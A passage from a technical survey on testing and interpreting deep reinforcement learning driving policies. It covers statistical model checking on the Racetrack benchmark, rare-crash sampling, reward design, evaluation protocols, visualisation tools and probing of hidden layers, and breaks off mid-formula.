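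The same pattern appeared within a single map, Barto-big at three times its original size, when the researchers compared a bad network with a good one. Near the starting line, where the bad network hardly ever reached the goal, analyzing it took less time than analyzing the good network. In the first bend, where the bad network's runs could succeed or fail, some cells took more than ten times as long. A developer monitoring a network throughout training can therefore expect analysis to take longest midway through, when the network succeeds about half the time.

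To study map size separately, the researchers trained five networks of similar overall quality at each scale, up to five times the original width and height. The number of runs per cell barely changed with map size and depended much more on which of the five networks was driving. The time per cell grew linearly, probably because the same route crosses proportionally more cells on a larger map, so the collision check has more cells to look up.

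A complete heat map takes much more computation, because the number of cells grows too. At five times the scale, there are 25 times as many cells, and each one takes longer. The runs are independent, so a cluster of computers can do them in parallel.

Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds, an overhead Gros and colleagues considered negligible. For comparison, they analysed a simple hand-written policy that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates toward the goal. It needed more runs than the network because it took more risks and its results varied more. They caution that this is only one hand-written policy, but it shows that a neural network is not necessarily harder to analyse by sampling than ordinary code.

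### Crashes too rare to sample

A good network may not crash in any of the sampled runs. If the true crash probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no crash in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$. After 18,445 runs without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the network crashes less than once in about 6,100 runs. Showing that it never crashes would require a proof.

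An error of 0.01 is also too large to distinguish a crash probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. To estimate a crash probability $p$ to within 10% of its value, the tester needs about $384/p$ runs, which is 384,000 for one crash in a thousand runs and 384 million for one in a million.

Exact calculation does not have this problem. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that the rarity of an event does not hinder a model checker that goes through all the states. The number of states can stop it, but even the largest of Bonet and Geffner's tracks has only 172,216 reachable states. A program could call the network once in each state and then solve for all the crash probabilities together. Sampling a single cell with 18,445 runs of ten steps takes more calls. Sampling becomes worthwhile when the map is much larger or the model includes traffic.

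On such models, testers can use importance sampling, which makes rare crashes more frequent and corrects for the change afterwards. In Racetrack, they could raise the noise from 20% to 50%, then multiply each run's weight by 0.2/0.5 for every failed action and by 0.8/0.5 for every successful one. The weighted average then estimates the crash probability at 20% noise. The method works well if the altered model produces typical crashes more often. If it mostly produces crashes that are very unlikely in the original model, a few runs with large weights dominate the result.

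The alternative, importance splitting, leaves the model unchanged and breaks the rare event into less rare stages. If one run in ten gets dangerously close to a wall, one in ten of those gets closer still, and so on through four stages, the crash probability is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. The program estimates each stage's probability separately. It discards the safest runs, copies the more dangerous ones up to the moment they passed the last threshold, and continues each copy with new random draws. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the thresholds lie. The tester also needs a measure of danger. In Racetrack, a natural candidate is the free road ahead minus the car's stopping distance.

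In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) compared these approaches on a more realistic task. A simulated car has four seconds to change lanes around an obstacle, with two other vehicles nearby. Conventional control software drives the car, and the only randomness comes from a statistical model of the errors made by a neural network that detects obstacles by laser. The researchers estimated how often the car would break each of four traffic rules. Their reference estimates came from 100,000 plain runs. Splitting started with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

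| Traffic rule | Reference | 250 plain runs | Splitting from 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.88% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0% | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0% | 0.035% |

Plain sampling found no violations of three of the rules, which could be mistaken for evidence of safety. Splitting gave reasonable estimates for violations with probabilities of a few in a thousand. For the rarest violation, its average estimate was seven times the reference value, and the results varied widely between repetitions. That reference value is uncertain, since it corresponds to only about five violations in 100,000 runs. Splitting also used more computing than the table shows, because it simulated parts of many runs again at each stage. Importance sampling did much worse.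 One version estimated the probability of violating the safe-distance rule as about one in 70 million, when the reference value was almost one in a hundred.

Innes and Ramamoorthy add that their method does not guarantee an error bound for a fixed number of runs. It may find a danger that plain sampling misses, but unlike DSMC, it does not provide a 95% confidence statement.

### Newer statistics

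Work since 2024 has made the guarantees more reliable and extended them to more questions. A crash probability doesn't measure how badly or how slowly the other runs went. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) added quantiles to the modes tool, so a tester can estimate the number of steps within which 95% of runs end. It also added the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of a chosen lowest fraction of results, such as the lowest 5% of returns.

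Both rest on an inequality that bounds the whole distribution of results at once. With $n$ runs, the observed share of runs below any threshold differs from the true share by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, for all thresholds simultaneously, with confidence $1 - \delta$. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence this again comes to 18,445 runs. A tester who has already collected that many for the crash probability can therefore get the distribution of driving times from the same runs. (To guarantee both results jointly, they would have to divide the permitted 5% between them.)

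Other advances concern models whose transition probabilities are unknown, such as the chance that the brakes fail on a real road, and have to be estimated from data. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reduced the number of samples this takes by up to a factor of 100, mainly by using tighter confidence intervals. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) also made it possible to stop early. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at the same time with, say, 95% confidence, however long the sampling goes on, so the tester can check the results after every sample and stop at any point. The paper's tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than earlier tools. These savings do not carry over directly to Racetrack, where the probabilities are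 known and the network has already fixed every action, but confidence sequences would still allow a tester to stop early without losing the guarantee.

The comparison with the optimal policy is harder to extend to large models, because value iteration has to store a value for every state. D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies at random, evaluate each one by simulation and keep the best, which takes very little memory. This gives only a lower limit on the best achievable result, since there may be a better policy outside the sample. The limit would probably be of little use on Racetrack, because when Gros and colleagues let a car choose its actions at random, the estimated probability of reaching the goal was zero from most cells.

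### Simulators without a formal model

*PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, removes the need for a JANI model. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface with one function to start a run and another to carry out an action. The environment still has to be executable, but its code can be arbitrarily complex.

In the ProcGrid Traffic Gym, the driving environment with random maps, PyDSMC estimated a 0.84 probability of reaching the goal and a 0.08 probability of crashing into a wall, both averaged over maps. The remaining runs presumably hit another vehicle or reached the 100-step limit. The analysis took about two minutes.

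PyDSMC offers provably correct confidence intervals, but by default it uses the standard ones, which need about half as many runs and can be wrong more often than stated. For average returns, some of the provably correct methods are guaranteed only if the user enters correct values for the lowest and highest possible returns. The *PyDSMC* paper gives the highest return in the traffic environment as 150, but the rewards it lists add up to as much as 250, and the measured average was 209. If the program ran with the limit of 150, the guarantee for that average does not hold. Crash and goal probabilities avoid this problem because every run counts as either 0 or 1.

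## Comparing training methods by the driving they produce

Researchers usually judge a training method by its learning curve, which plots the average return of recent training runs, or episodes, against the number of episodes. On Racetrack, they can also sample drives by the trained network to estimate how often it reaches the goal from each cell. The learning curve often doesn't reflect how well the network drives, partly because of the reward.

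### What the reward teaches

If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, the average return equals the probability of reaching the goal. But this reward is too sparse for training on large problems, as Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) explain in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*. An untrained car almost never reaches a distant goal, so nearly every episode would have a return of 0 and the network would have nothing to learn from.

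Researchers therefore train on a substitute. In 2022, for example, Gros and colleagues used a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −50 to −20 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99. The crash penalty gives the agent feedback from the first episodes on.

The size of the penalty determines how well a car has to drive before driving pays at all. A car that stands still or circles collects 0. Suppose the goal is 30 steps away, so that reaching it is worth about 75 after discounting, and let $c$ be the crash penalty. A car that reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes earns more than a stationary one only if

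$$75\,p > c\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{75+c}.$$

The threshold is 21% for a penalty of 20, 40% for 50, and 87% for 500. A half-trained car falls far short of 87%, so it learns to stand still or circle and gets no more practice at reaching the goal. Gros and colleagues saw this with heavier penalties.

The formula doesn't explain why their cars learned to crash quickly under lighter penalties, because any crash earns less than standing still. A likely cause is that a small penalty barely lowers the Q-values of reckless actions, so errors in the network's estimates can outweigh it.

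Light crash penalties also reward risky driving. Suppose a careful car needs 40 steps and succeeds in 95% of its runs, while a fast car needs only 20 steps. Without a penalty, the fast car gets the higher return if it succeeds in at least 78% of its runs. With a penalty of 50, at the heavy end of the range, it needs 84%, so a car that crashes in 15% of its runs can still get a higher return than one that crashes in 5%.

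Other rewards also have side effects. Gros and colleagues (2020) tried penalizing every step, which matches the aim of finishing quickly more directly, but training converged very poorly, possibly because a car that hasn't found the goal can avoid further penalties by crashing. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* instead gives a penalty of 5 for each step on which the car stands still. Over a full episode of 100 steps, the penalties total about 317 after discounting, far more than the 50 for a crash, so the car no longer benefits from waiting. A car that drives in circles avoids the penalty because its position keeps changing.

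### What a learning curve leaves out

Even with a well-chosen reward, a learning curve measures the network during training, not the finished network. The car takes some random actions to explore, and the network changes while the program collects the returns. In 2022, Gros and colleagues plotted the average return over the preceding 500 episodes, so each point on their curves mixes the results of many slightly different networks.

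Gros and colleagues used PyDSMC, the sampling tool for Gymnasium environments, to measure how much this matters. They trained networks on Racetrack and other tasks, and after every training step they ran separate tests without exploration. Most of the time, the learning curve lay outside the 95% confidence interval of the test results. The two curves also peaked at different times, so a developer who kept the network from the peak of the learning curve would have had one that drove considerably worse than the best. Averaging over ten trainings did not remove the discrepancy. In a few cases the learning curve was accurate enough, but nobody could have recognised these cases without running the tests.

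A network can also become less safe while its success rate rises. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) followed a small wheeled robot as it learned to navigate without a map. The study tracked both the success rate and a "safe rate", which measures how far the network's decisions satisfy a list of safety properties over whole regions of inputs. After many successful rounds of training, the safe rate dropped, although the success rate suggested that the robot had solved the task. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the safe rate followed the reward.

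### More training and a new weak spot

Gros and colleagues compared, cell by cell, a network's driving on the Barto-big map after 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. The additional training raised the probability of reaching the goal overall, but in an area near the start the probability fell below 0.25. The learning curve peaked at 90,000 episodes, slightly above its level at 70,000, so anyone choosing by the curve would take the later network.

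An average can hide such a drop. If the area contains 5% of the cells and its goal probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the average over the map falls by 0.03, and an improvement of 0.04 in all the other cells more than offsets it. Discounting hides the drop further because the return gives the least weight to the cells with the longest drives. Reaching the goal is worth about 55 from 60 steps away and about 96 from 5 steps away.

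Gros and colleagues do not trace why driving in this area got worse. The probable cause is that the network uses the same weights for the whole track, so corrections for one part shift the Q-values elsewhere. If two accelerations had nearly equal Q-values near the start, a small shift could change which one was higher, and the car would then take a different line on every run from there.

The comparison covers one pair of networks on one map, so it does not show how often extra training does this kind of damage. A developer who sees it can keep the earlier network or continue training with more episodes that start in the weak area, two options that are not apparent from the learning curve.

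### Starting on the line or anywhere

Starting positions had an even larger effect on Ring, the map with more than one route to the goal. Gros and colleagues trained one network on episodes that all began on the starting line and another on episodes that began at random cells.

The car that always began on the starting line did not reach the goal until about 17,000 episodes into training. Until then it had never received a positive reward, because it had to complete a whole lap largely by luck to get one. With random starts, some episodes began a few cells from the goal, so the car reached it soon after training started. The network learned to drive the last stretch first and the cells farther from the goal later.

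When the car from the starting line finally succeeded, it happened to take the lower route. The Q-values along that route then rose, so the car chose it more often and reinforced it further. Training left out the upper part of the track completely. Declining exploration probably made this worse. In the 2020 study, the share of random actions started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.999 each episode until it reached its minimum of 0.01% after about 9,200 episodes. On a similar schedule, a car that first finds the goal after 17,000 episodes would hardly ever try another route.

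The network trained from random starting cells had practice on both routes. But its learning curve can't be compared directly with the other network's, because many of its episodes start close to the goal, so discounting reduces their return less. Its average return would be higher even if both networks drove equally well.

Neglecting the upper route is a fault only in some tasks. The car may never need that route if every drive begins on the starting line and nothing blocks the lower one. But if the car must be able to start anywhere on the map, the network is useless over a large part of it.

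### Learning from reward or from an expert

Imitation learning avoids the long search for the goal by training a network to copy an expert. In 2020, Gros and colleagues compared it with deep Q-learning on Racetrack. Their expert was A\*, a search algorithm that finds a route with the fewest steps.

In passive imitation, the researchers choose states in advance and the expert supplies the best acceleration for each. They prepared six data sets, which differed, for instance, in whether they included complete drives or only states with a single best action. Active imitation also uses states from the network's own driving. In the study's method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the network drives, the expert supplies the best acceleration for each state the network visited, and the researchers add these answers to the data and train the network again. This teaches the network what to do after its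 own mistakes.

| Method | Training material | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passive imitation, linear models | Six data sets of about 100,000 states each | 12 |
| Passive imitation, neural networks | The same six data sets | 120 |
| DAgger | The same, plus 100,000 states from the network's own driving | 120 |
| Deep Q-learning | 100,000 episodes, without an expert | 8 |

The study reports the best candidate for each method. It tested candidates from three kinds of start: at rest on the starting line, at rest anywhere, and already moving anywhere. It ran each kind with and without the 10% chance that an action fails. In each setting, every candidate drove 10,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps from the same starting states.

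All the methods reached the goal every time from the starting line without noise. With noise, deep Q-learning reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger. It also had the highest success rate in the other settings, while DAgger did better than passive imitation and the linear models did worst.

Judging the networks by single decisions gave a different ranking. The passively trained networks chose the optimal acceleration most often, while those trained with DAgger and deep Q-learning more often chose "fatal" actions, after which a crash is unavoidable. Yet the policies trained with these two methods crashed less on their own drives, so Gros and colleagues infer that they avoid places where they would make fatal mistakes. Step counts support this inference, since deep Q-learning's successful runs were the longest, exceeding even those of the linear models. The expert never errs,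 so it can safely take the shortest route close to walls, but a network that copies it imperfectly may crash there.

The gap in success rates is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears, because part of it comes from what the expert taught. A\* looks for a short route and ignores the chance that actions will fail, whereas deep Q-learning could train with the noise switched on and a penalty for crashing. On a small map, value iteration can compute the policy most likely to reach the goal under noise. That policy would be a more suitable expert, but the study did not try it.

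The training budgets were also unequal, although both were nominally 100,000. Deep Q-learning trained on 100,000 episodes and imitation on 100,000 labelled states. An episode contains many states, so deep Q-learning had far more experience to learn from, although it kept only 100,000 experiences in memory at a time. Imitation, however, had an expert to learn from and many more candidates to pick from.

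### Sending training to the weak regions

Tests that find where a network performs poorly can also be used to choose where it trains next. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* does this during training. After 10,000 ordinary episodes, the program pauses training, estimates the network's performance from every open cell, and adjusts the next 10,000 episodes accordingly. It does this ten times, for 110,000 episodes in total.

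In one version of the method, weak cells become more frequent starting points. If $E_i$ is the performance from cell $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the program starts an episode there with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1 - E_i + 0.2}{\sum_j (1 - E_j + 0.2)}.$$

A cell with a goal probability of 0.2 has a weight of 1, and a cell with 0.95 has a weight of 0.25, so training starts four times as often in the weaker cell. The 0.2 added to each weight keeps every cell in use, because the researchers found that a network otherwise tends to forget what it has learned. The other version leaves the starting points unchanged but trains the network more often on stored experiences from episodes that began in weak cells.

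Either version can measure performance by return or by goal probability, so a developer can direct training toward the goal probability without using it as a reward.

The researchers tested the method on Barto-big and on two maps of their own, River and Maze, which have dead ends that the car has to back out of. When they measured performance by return, its variance between cells fell by up to about 40% compared with ordinary deep Q-learning, most clearly on Maze, and the average return rose slightly. When they measured performance by goal probability, the average rose on River and Maze, with mostly larger gains in the difficult areas. It did not rise on Barto-big, which the researchers attribute to that map's simpler structure. They designed River and Maze to bring out local weaknesses, so the gains there may not be typical.

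Evaluation stages helped less when the underlying training algorithm was poor. Advantage actor-critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them, learned to drive only near the goal line on Maze. Adding evaluation stages enlarged the area where it could drive, but it still did much worse than deep Q-learning.

All methods had the same number of training episodes, but this count excludes the test runs used in evaluation stages. At an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell. On a map with 300 open cells, ten stages could take 2.2 million test runs, about twenty times the number of training episodes. Test runs take less computation because the program does not update the weights, but a fair comparison would give ordinary training the same computing time. The study also reports the best of several training runs for each method,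 which is little indication of what a developer can expect from a single training run.

Evaluation stages need many starting states, but a car that always begins on the starting line provides few. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, which solves this by saving states the car visits and starting later episodes from them. RARE also measures the network's weakness in a state by estimated regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the network's own, instead of by the probability of reaching the goal. A low goal probability may only mean that the state is difficult, in which case more practice there achieves little. To estimate the best possible performance, RARE uses the best result recorded so far for nearby states, and assumes a perfect score where it has no record.

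On one map with a fixed starting area, the car reached the goal with probability 0.5 when trained with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore (a method that returns to rarely visited states), and 0.74 with RARE. RARE also did better on Maze and on a larger map, but on River its returns were about the same as deep Q-learning's. These averages include only trainings in which the car found the goal at all. For example, if the car finds the goal in three of ten trainings and then reaches it in 80% of runs, the reported score is 0.8, but the average over all ten trainings is 0.24.

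### MoGym

Testing a network throughout its training is easier if training and analysis use the same model. MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, allows this for models written in JANI. It gives training programs access to a JANI model through the interface of OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, and passes the trained network to modes, a model checker, for sampling.

Its developers saved a Racetrack network every 1,000 episodes and estimated each saved network's probability of reaching the goal. The return was fairly steady late in training, but these probabilities ranged from about 20% to nearly the optimum. The best network reached 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for the optimal policy.

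On another model, in which a car crosses a city with traffic lights, the best network scored 86.57%, slightly above the optimum of 86.45%. No policy can beat the optimum, so the excess is sampling error. Picking the highest of many estimates favours those that happen to be too high, so a developer should retest the chosen network with new runs.

MoGym can load any MDP written in JANI, but a network may not be able to learn from it. Training failed on two of the four models its developers tried, one of lifts and one of a network protocol. They suspect that these models define actions in a way that suits verification better than learning.

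### A fair protocol

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experimental result as "a claim supported by a protocol". The protocol should specify, among other things, the tasks, training budget, random seeds, measures and tuning rules.

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the exploratory actions. More test runs measure one network more precisely but don't show what another seed would produce. If goal probabilities vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over ten networks has a standard error of about 0.05, however many runs each network drives. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of 0.07, so an apparent advantage of 0.05 could easily be chance.

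Gros and colleagues report both the average and the best of ten seeds, because papers mostly give the average while developers deploy the best network. Both figures are useful if every method has the same number of attempts, but the best of 120 candidates will usually beat the best of 8 even if the methods are equally good. Failed training runs should count in the average, or at least be reported beside it.

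Steps are a better unit for the training budget than episodes, because a car that crashes early has short episodes. The count should include expert labels, test runs that influence training, and the search for good settings. For example, *DSMC Evaluation Stages* chose its reward values to suit ordinary deep Q-learning, which if anything favoured the baseline over the paper's own method.

Researchers should report results for separate regions of the map as well as for the whole map, and give the worst region's result alongside the average. They should define the regions before seeing any results, for example by distance from the goal or by corner, because otherwise they can nearly always find some region where a new method does better.

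Researchers should also fix the starting states, speeds, noise level and step limit in advance, and use separate tests for choosing a network and for reporting its performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that changing the seed does not make a familiar test new. A method tuned on one rush-hour traffic pattern should be given different patterns in the final test. This is hard to do on a single Racetrack map, because training from random starting cells already covers the whole track.

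Because the ProcGrid Traffic Gym generates its maps, researchers can more easily reserve unseen ones for the final test. To make learning feasible, Gros and colleagues begin with small, straight roads without traffic and gradually add other road types and vehicles. They report that their networks generalise across maps, but they do not compare success on small training maps with success on larger ones. Researchers could test this by running the same networks on maps of increasing size and reporting separate results for junctions, ice and heavy traffic. Unseen maps from the same generator still consist of the same 16 kinds of tile, so testing a network on unfamiliar kinds of road would mean leaving some of those kinds out of training.

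## Inspecting what a network has learned

Crash probabilities show which of two networks crashes more often, but not why either one crashes. A crash map colours the cell where a run starts, which may be twenty steps from the wall it hits. To learn more, researchers draw the runs and the network's outputs, or examine the numbers in its hidden layers. Almost all published work on toy roads uses drawings. Most studies of hidden layers concern larger driving models.

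### Drawing the runs

*TraceVis* (2021) introduced a three-dimensional viewer for the runs that deep statistical model checking produces. The user selects a starting cell and velocity, and the viewer puts a box on each piece of wall that the car hits, with taller boxes where crashes are more likely.

Two cells with the same colour on a crash map can look different in this view. Suppose 30% of the runs from each cell end in a crash. The crashes from one cell may all happen at a single corner, which suggests a local fault that more training there might fix. Those from the other may be spread over every wall along the route, which suggests that the car generally drives too fast.

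The viewer also draws the runs. Because of the noise, a single starting state leads to many different runs, and hundreds of overlapping lines are unreadable. According to the project's page, also called *TraceVis*, the viewer can group runs by the cell where they end, with successful groups in blue and crashed ones in orange to red. It can also merge runs into arcs whose height shows how often the car takes each path, or plot time on the vertical axis, which separates fast runs from slow ones on the same route. An analyst can open a crashed group to check whether its runs share an early event, such as a failed braking action one corner before the wall. The picture doesn't show how close the network came to choosing a different action.

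### Drawing the Q-values

The car acts only on the highest of the network's nine Q-values, but a Q-Glyph, a small round symbol, shows all nine. Eight spikes around the rim represent the accelerations that change the velocity, each placed in the direction of its acceleration. A spike points outwards if its Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative, and its length shows the size. A ring in the centre shows the sign and size of the Q-value for "no change". One long outward spike means a clear preference, and several of similar length mean a close decision.

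The same tool has two simpler symbols. One is a raindrop shape that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. The other points in an average direction,

$$\vec d = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i\, \vec a_i,$$

where $\vec a_i$ is an acceleration and $\omega_i$ its Q-value, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. This average can mislead. If swerving left and swerving right are equally good and all other actions are worthless, the two cancel, and the symbol looks the same as for a network with no preference at all. The Q-value of "no change" never counts, because the formula multiplies it by an acceleration of zero.

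While choosing a scale for these symbols, the developers found impossible Q-values. The rewards in training lay between −100 and 100, yet some networks predicted Q-values below −1,500, while the highest were only slightly above 100. If a run earns a single reward, at its end, discounting can only shrink it, so all true Q-values lie within the range of the rewards. Even with a penalty of 5 for every step at a standstill, as in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the discounted penalties of an endless run total at most $5/(1-0.99) = 500$.

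The network's Q-values are therefore estimates, and for bad actions their size may mean very little. The errors are probably so one-sided because of how deep Q-learning works. If the network overrates an action, the car tries it and training lowers the value, but if it underrates an action, the car avoids it, and training rarely corrects the mistake once exploration has faded. The mistake also hardly spreads, because each update uses only the highest Q-value of the next state. A car can therefore drive well with absurd values for actions it never takes, and an action valued at −1,500 isn't necessarily fifteen times as dangerous as one valued at −100.

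These values also make the symbols harder to draw. By default, the tool clips values to the range −100 to 100, so −100 and −1,500 look identical. If the user asks for the full range, the tool divides by the largest absolute value, which shrinks a Q-value of 90 to about 6% of the maximum length and makes good actions hard to tell apart.

Symbols from several networks can be stacked over the same cell. On the Maze map, this showed that a network saved after 70% of its training steered toward the goal from several cells where the finished network stood still, although the Q-values had barely changed. On River, which has several goals, one network drove to the upper-left goal, the first it had found during training, even from places closer to another goal. A goal probability would not reveal these detours as long as they succeeded.

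The tool is also fast enough to show moving cars, which the crash maps leave out. In 3.2 seconds, it evaluated ten networks on all 606 free cells of Maze at 121 velocities per cell, about 733,000 evaluations in total.

The developers tested the tool on 20 people who already knew about Markov decision processes and network training. Participants correctly answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about single networks and 95% of questions that asked them to find regions where further training had made a network worse. When asked to choose the best of nine discount factors, 43% picked 0.95 and 38% picked 0.99, both of which the developers consider good choices. Most participants (55%) preferred the raindrop that shows only the chosen action, while 30%, mainly the more experienced, preferred the Q-Glyph. The study shows that trained people can read the symbols, but it had no comparison group,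 so they might have done just as well with a crash map.

### A controlled study with traffic

Gros and colleagues included a comparison group in their 2025 study of the ProcGrid Traffic Gym, the grid world with random maps and other vehicles. Their viewer for this environment looks for critical states, in which a crash will follow within $D$ steps unless the network's car or another vehicle changes its velocity. At each position on the map, a symbol with four rings shows how often $D$ was 0, 1, 2 or 3, with actual crashes in the centre. The user can filter these states by speed, traffic or outcome, and open a single run to compare the car's intended path with its actual path.

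Gros and colleagues paid 68 students €20 each and divided them into two equal groups. One group used the full viewer. The other used a reduced version that drew the runs and marked where noise had occurred, but left out the overview, velocities, actions and highlighting of critical states. Everyone first practised for as long as they liked.

In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to classify situations chosen by the researchers. They decided whether a situation was critical and, for example, whether noise had caused the accident, whether it had been avoidable, or whether the car had escaped by luck. The group with the full viewer did better on all questions but one, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the p-values in the chart range from 0.08 to 1.00). The chart gives results for six situations, although the text mentions seven. With 34 people in each group,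 two success rates near 50% have to differ by about 24 percentage points to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Gros and colleagues write in their introduction that users of the viewer classified situations better, but these results do not establish that.

The categories were also hard to apply. The paper labels one example "unavoidable accident" in a caption and "accident caused by noise" in the text.

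In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find one situation of each of the seven types and explain why it fit that type. Two experts graded the answers. The group with the full viewer gave about 15% more correct answers. It also correctly explained 90% of its correct answers, a 22% improvement on the other group. Both gains were significant at the 1% level. The effect was medium-sized for correct answers and large for answers that were both correct and correctly explained.

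The viewer marks and filters critical states, which should make them faster to find, and the other group had to work out each velocity from the previous step. The result is therefore good evidence that the viewer helps people search. It is less clear whether it also helped them understand the network, because nobody asked them to predict what the network would do in a new situation. Also, the participants were students, whereas Gros and colleagues designed the viewer for experts who approve networks for use.

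### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map scores each input by its influence on an output. The simplest score is the derivative $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the Q-value of action $a$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly. For a camera image, the scores form a picture in which more influential pixels are brighter. Motzkus and Bernhard object in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) that such maps show where a driving model focuses, but not what it has learned to represent. They add that a driving decision usually has several causes and that the map highlights only the most prominent one.

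On Racetrack, changing only one wall distance also tends to produce an impossible state, so a high score may mean little. To find out whether a car brakes because of its distance from the wall or because of its position, researchers can instead move the wall back two cells, let the program recompute the distances, and run the network again. If the car still brakes in the old place, the network is relying on its position.

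A probe is a small model that tries to read a chosen quantity from a hidden layer. If $h$ stands for the 64 outputs of a hidden layer, a linear probe computes

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b,$$

and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on many states while the network's own weights stay fixed. If $\hat y$ is accurate in new states, the layer contains that quantity in a form that is easy to read. Fitting a probe to each layer in turn shows where a quantity first appears, as *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did for a network that generates driving manoeuvres.

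A probe can be accurate even when the network doesn't use the quantity it predicts. Velocity, for example, is an input to a Racetrack network, so a probe will probably find it in the first hidden layer regardless. A better target is something the network would have to compute, such as the stopping distance $v(v-1)/2$, and the probe should beat a second one fitted directly to the 15 inputs. Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe itself. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which linear probes did well even on random control tasks, because layers with many dimensions make such tasks easy to fit. This is less likely with 64 units and thousands of states, but repeating the fit with shuffled labels is an easy check.

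Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change it and see what the car does. They could shift $h$ along $w$ until the probe's speed estimate rises by two cells per step, then check whether the network brakes as a faster car should. On a small map, they can compare its action with the correct one, computed by value iteration. They can also estimate by sampling how the change affects the crash probability.

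To check what the internal features of a camera-based model stand for, researchers first have to label what is in the images. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how a scene will develop and choose an action. They needed labels for cars, lanes and traffic lights in 300 images, and produced most of them with map data and other neural networks. If a feature and a label disagree, either could be wrong. Racetrack provides exact labels without this work, but no published study seems to have run these experiments on a Racetrack network.

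### Right action, wrong reason

A network can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem, called causal confusion, in 2019. In their example, the driver's view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in front of the car. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking and drives worse than it would have without seeing the light.

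Something similar could happen on Racetrack if the network also received the previous acceleration as an input. An expert who slows from six cells per step to a stop brakes six times in a row, and for five of those the previous action was also braking. A network that just repeats the previous action gets those five right but misses the first, so when it drives, it never starts braking and the car hits the wall.

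The standard inputs avoid this problem because they describe only the present state. In a variant that adds the previous acceleration as an input, researchers could test for the problem exactly by holding position and velocity fixed and feeding in each of the nine possible previous accelerations. Position and velocity determine the best action, so any change in the network's choice would come from the previous acceleration, which should not affect it.

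DAgger, the imitation method in which the expert labels states from the network's own driving, should reduce the problem. It adds states in which the car is heading for a wall and has not yet braked, where repeating the previous action is clearly wrong. De Haan and colleagues proposed training a policy that works with different subsets of the inputs, then using a few expert answers or test drives to find the subset that gives the best driving.

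The closest recent evidence from traffic is in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Jeon and colleagues trained policies on recorded traffic in GPUDrive, the fast simulator without realistic images, and then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. Cars that were alone left the road more often and made less progress toward their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way.

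But empty roads are also unusual in their training data, and a network may drive badly in any unfamiliar scene. The drop in performance shrank with more training data, which fits both explanations. A generator such as the ProcGrid Traffic Gym could help tell them apart, since it can produce as many empty roads as busy ones for training.

### Inside larger driving models

Jeon and colleagues also looked at what the policies predict about other vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and fitted probes to predict from the hidden layers which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They subtracted the performance of a probe fitted to the raw inputs, to discount what could be read directly from those inputs. In the policy trained by imitation, the advantage of the hidden-layer probes grew with training data up to about 10,000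 scenes and then levelled off.

Before collisions, the predictions came too late. The probe's signal for the squares next to the car rose clearly only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in that time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that there was little data.

They then changed the predictions. To the hidden features $g_o$ of another vehicle, they added the probe's weights for a chosen future square,

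$$g_o' = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s,$$

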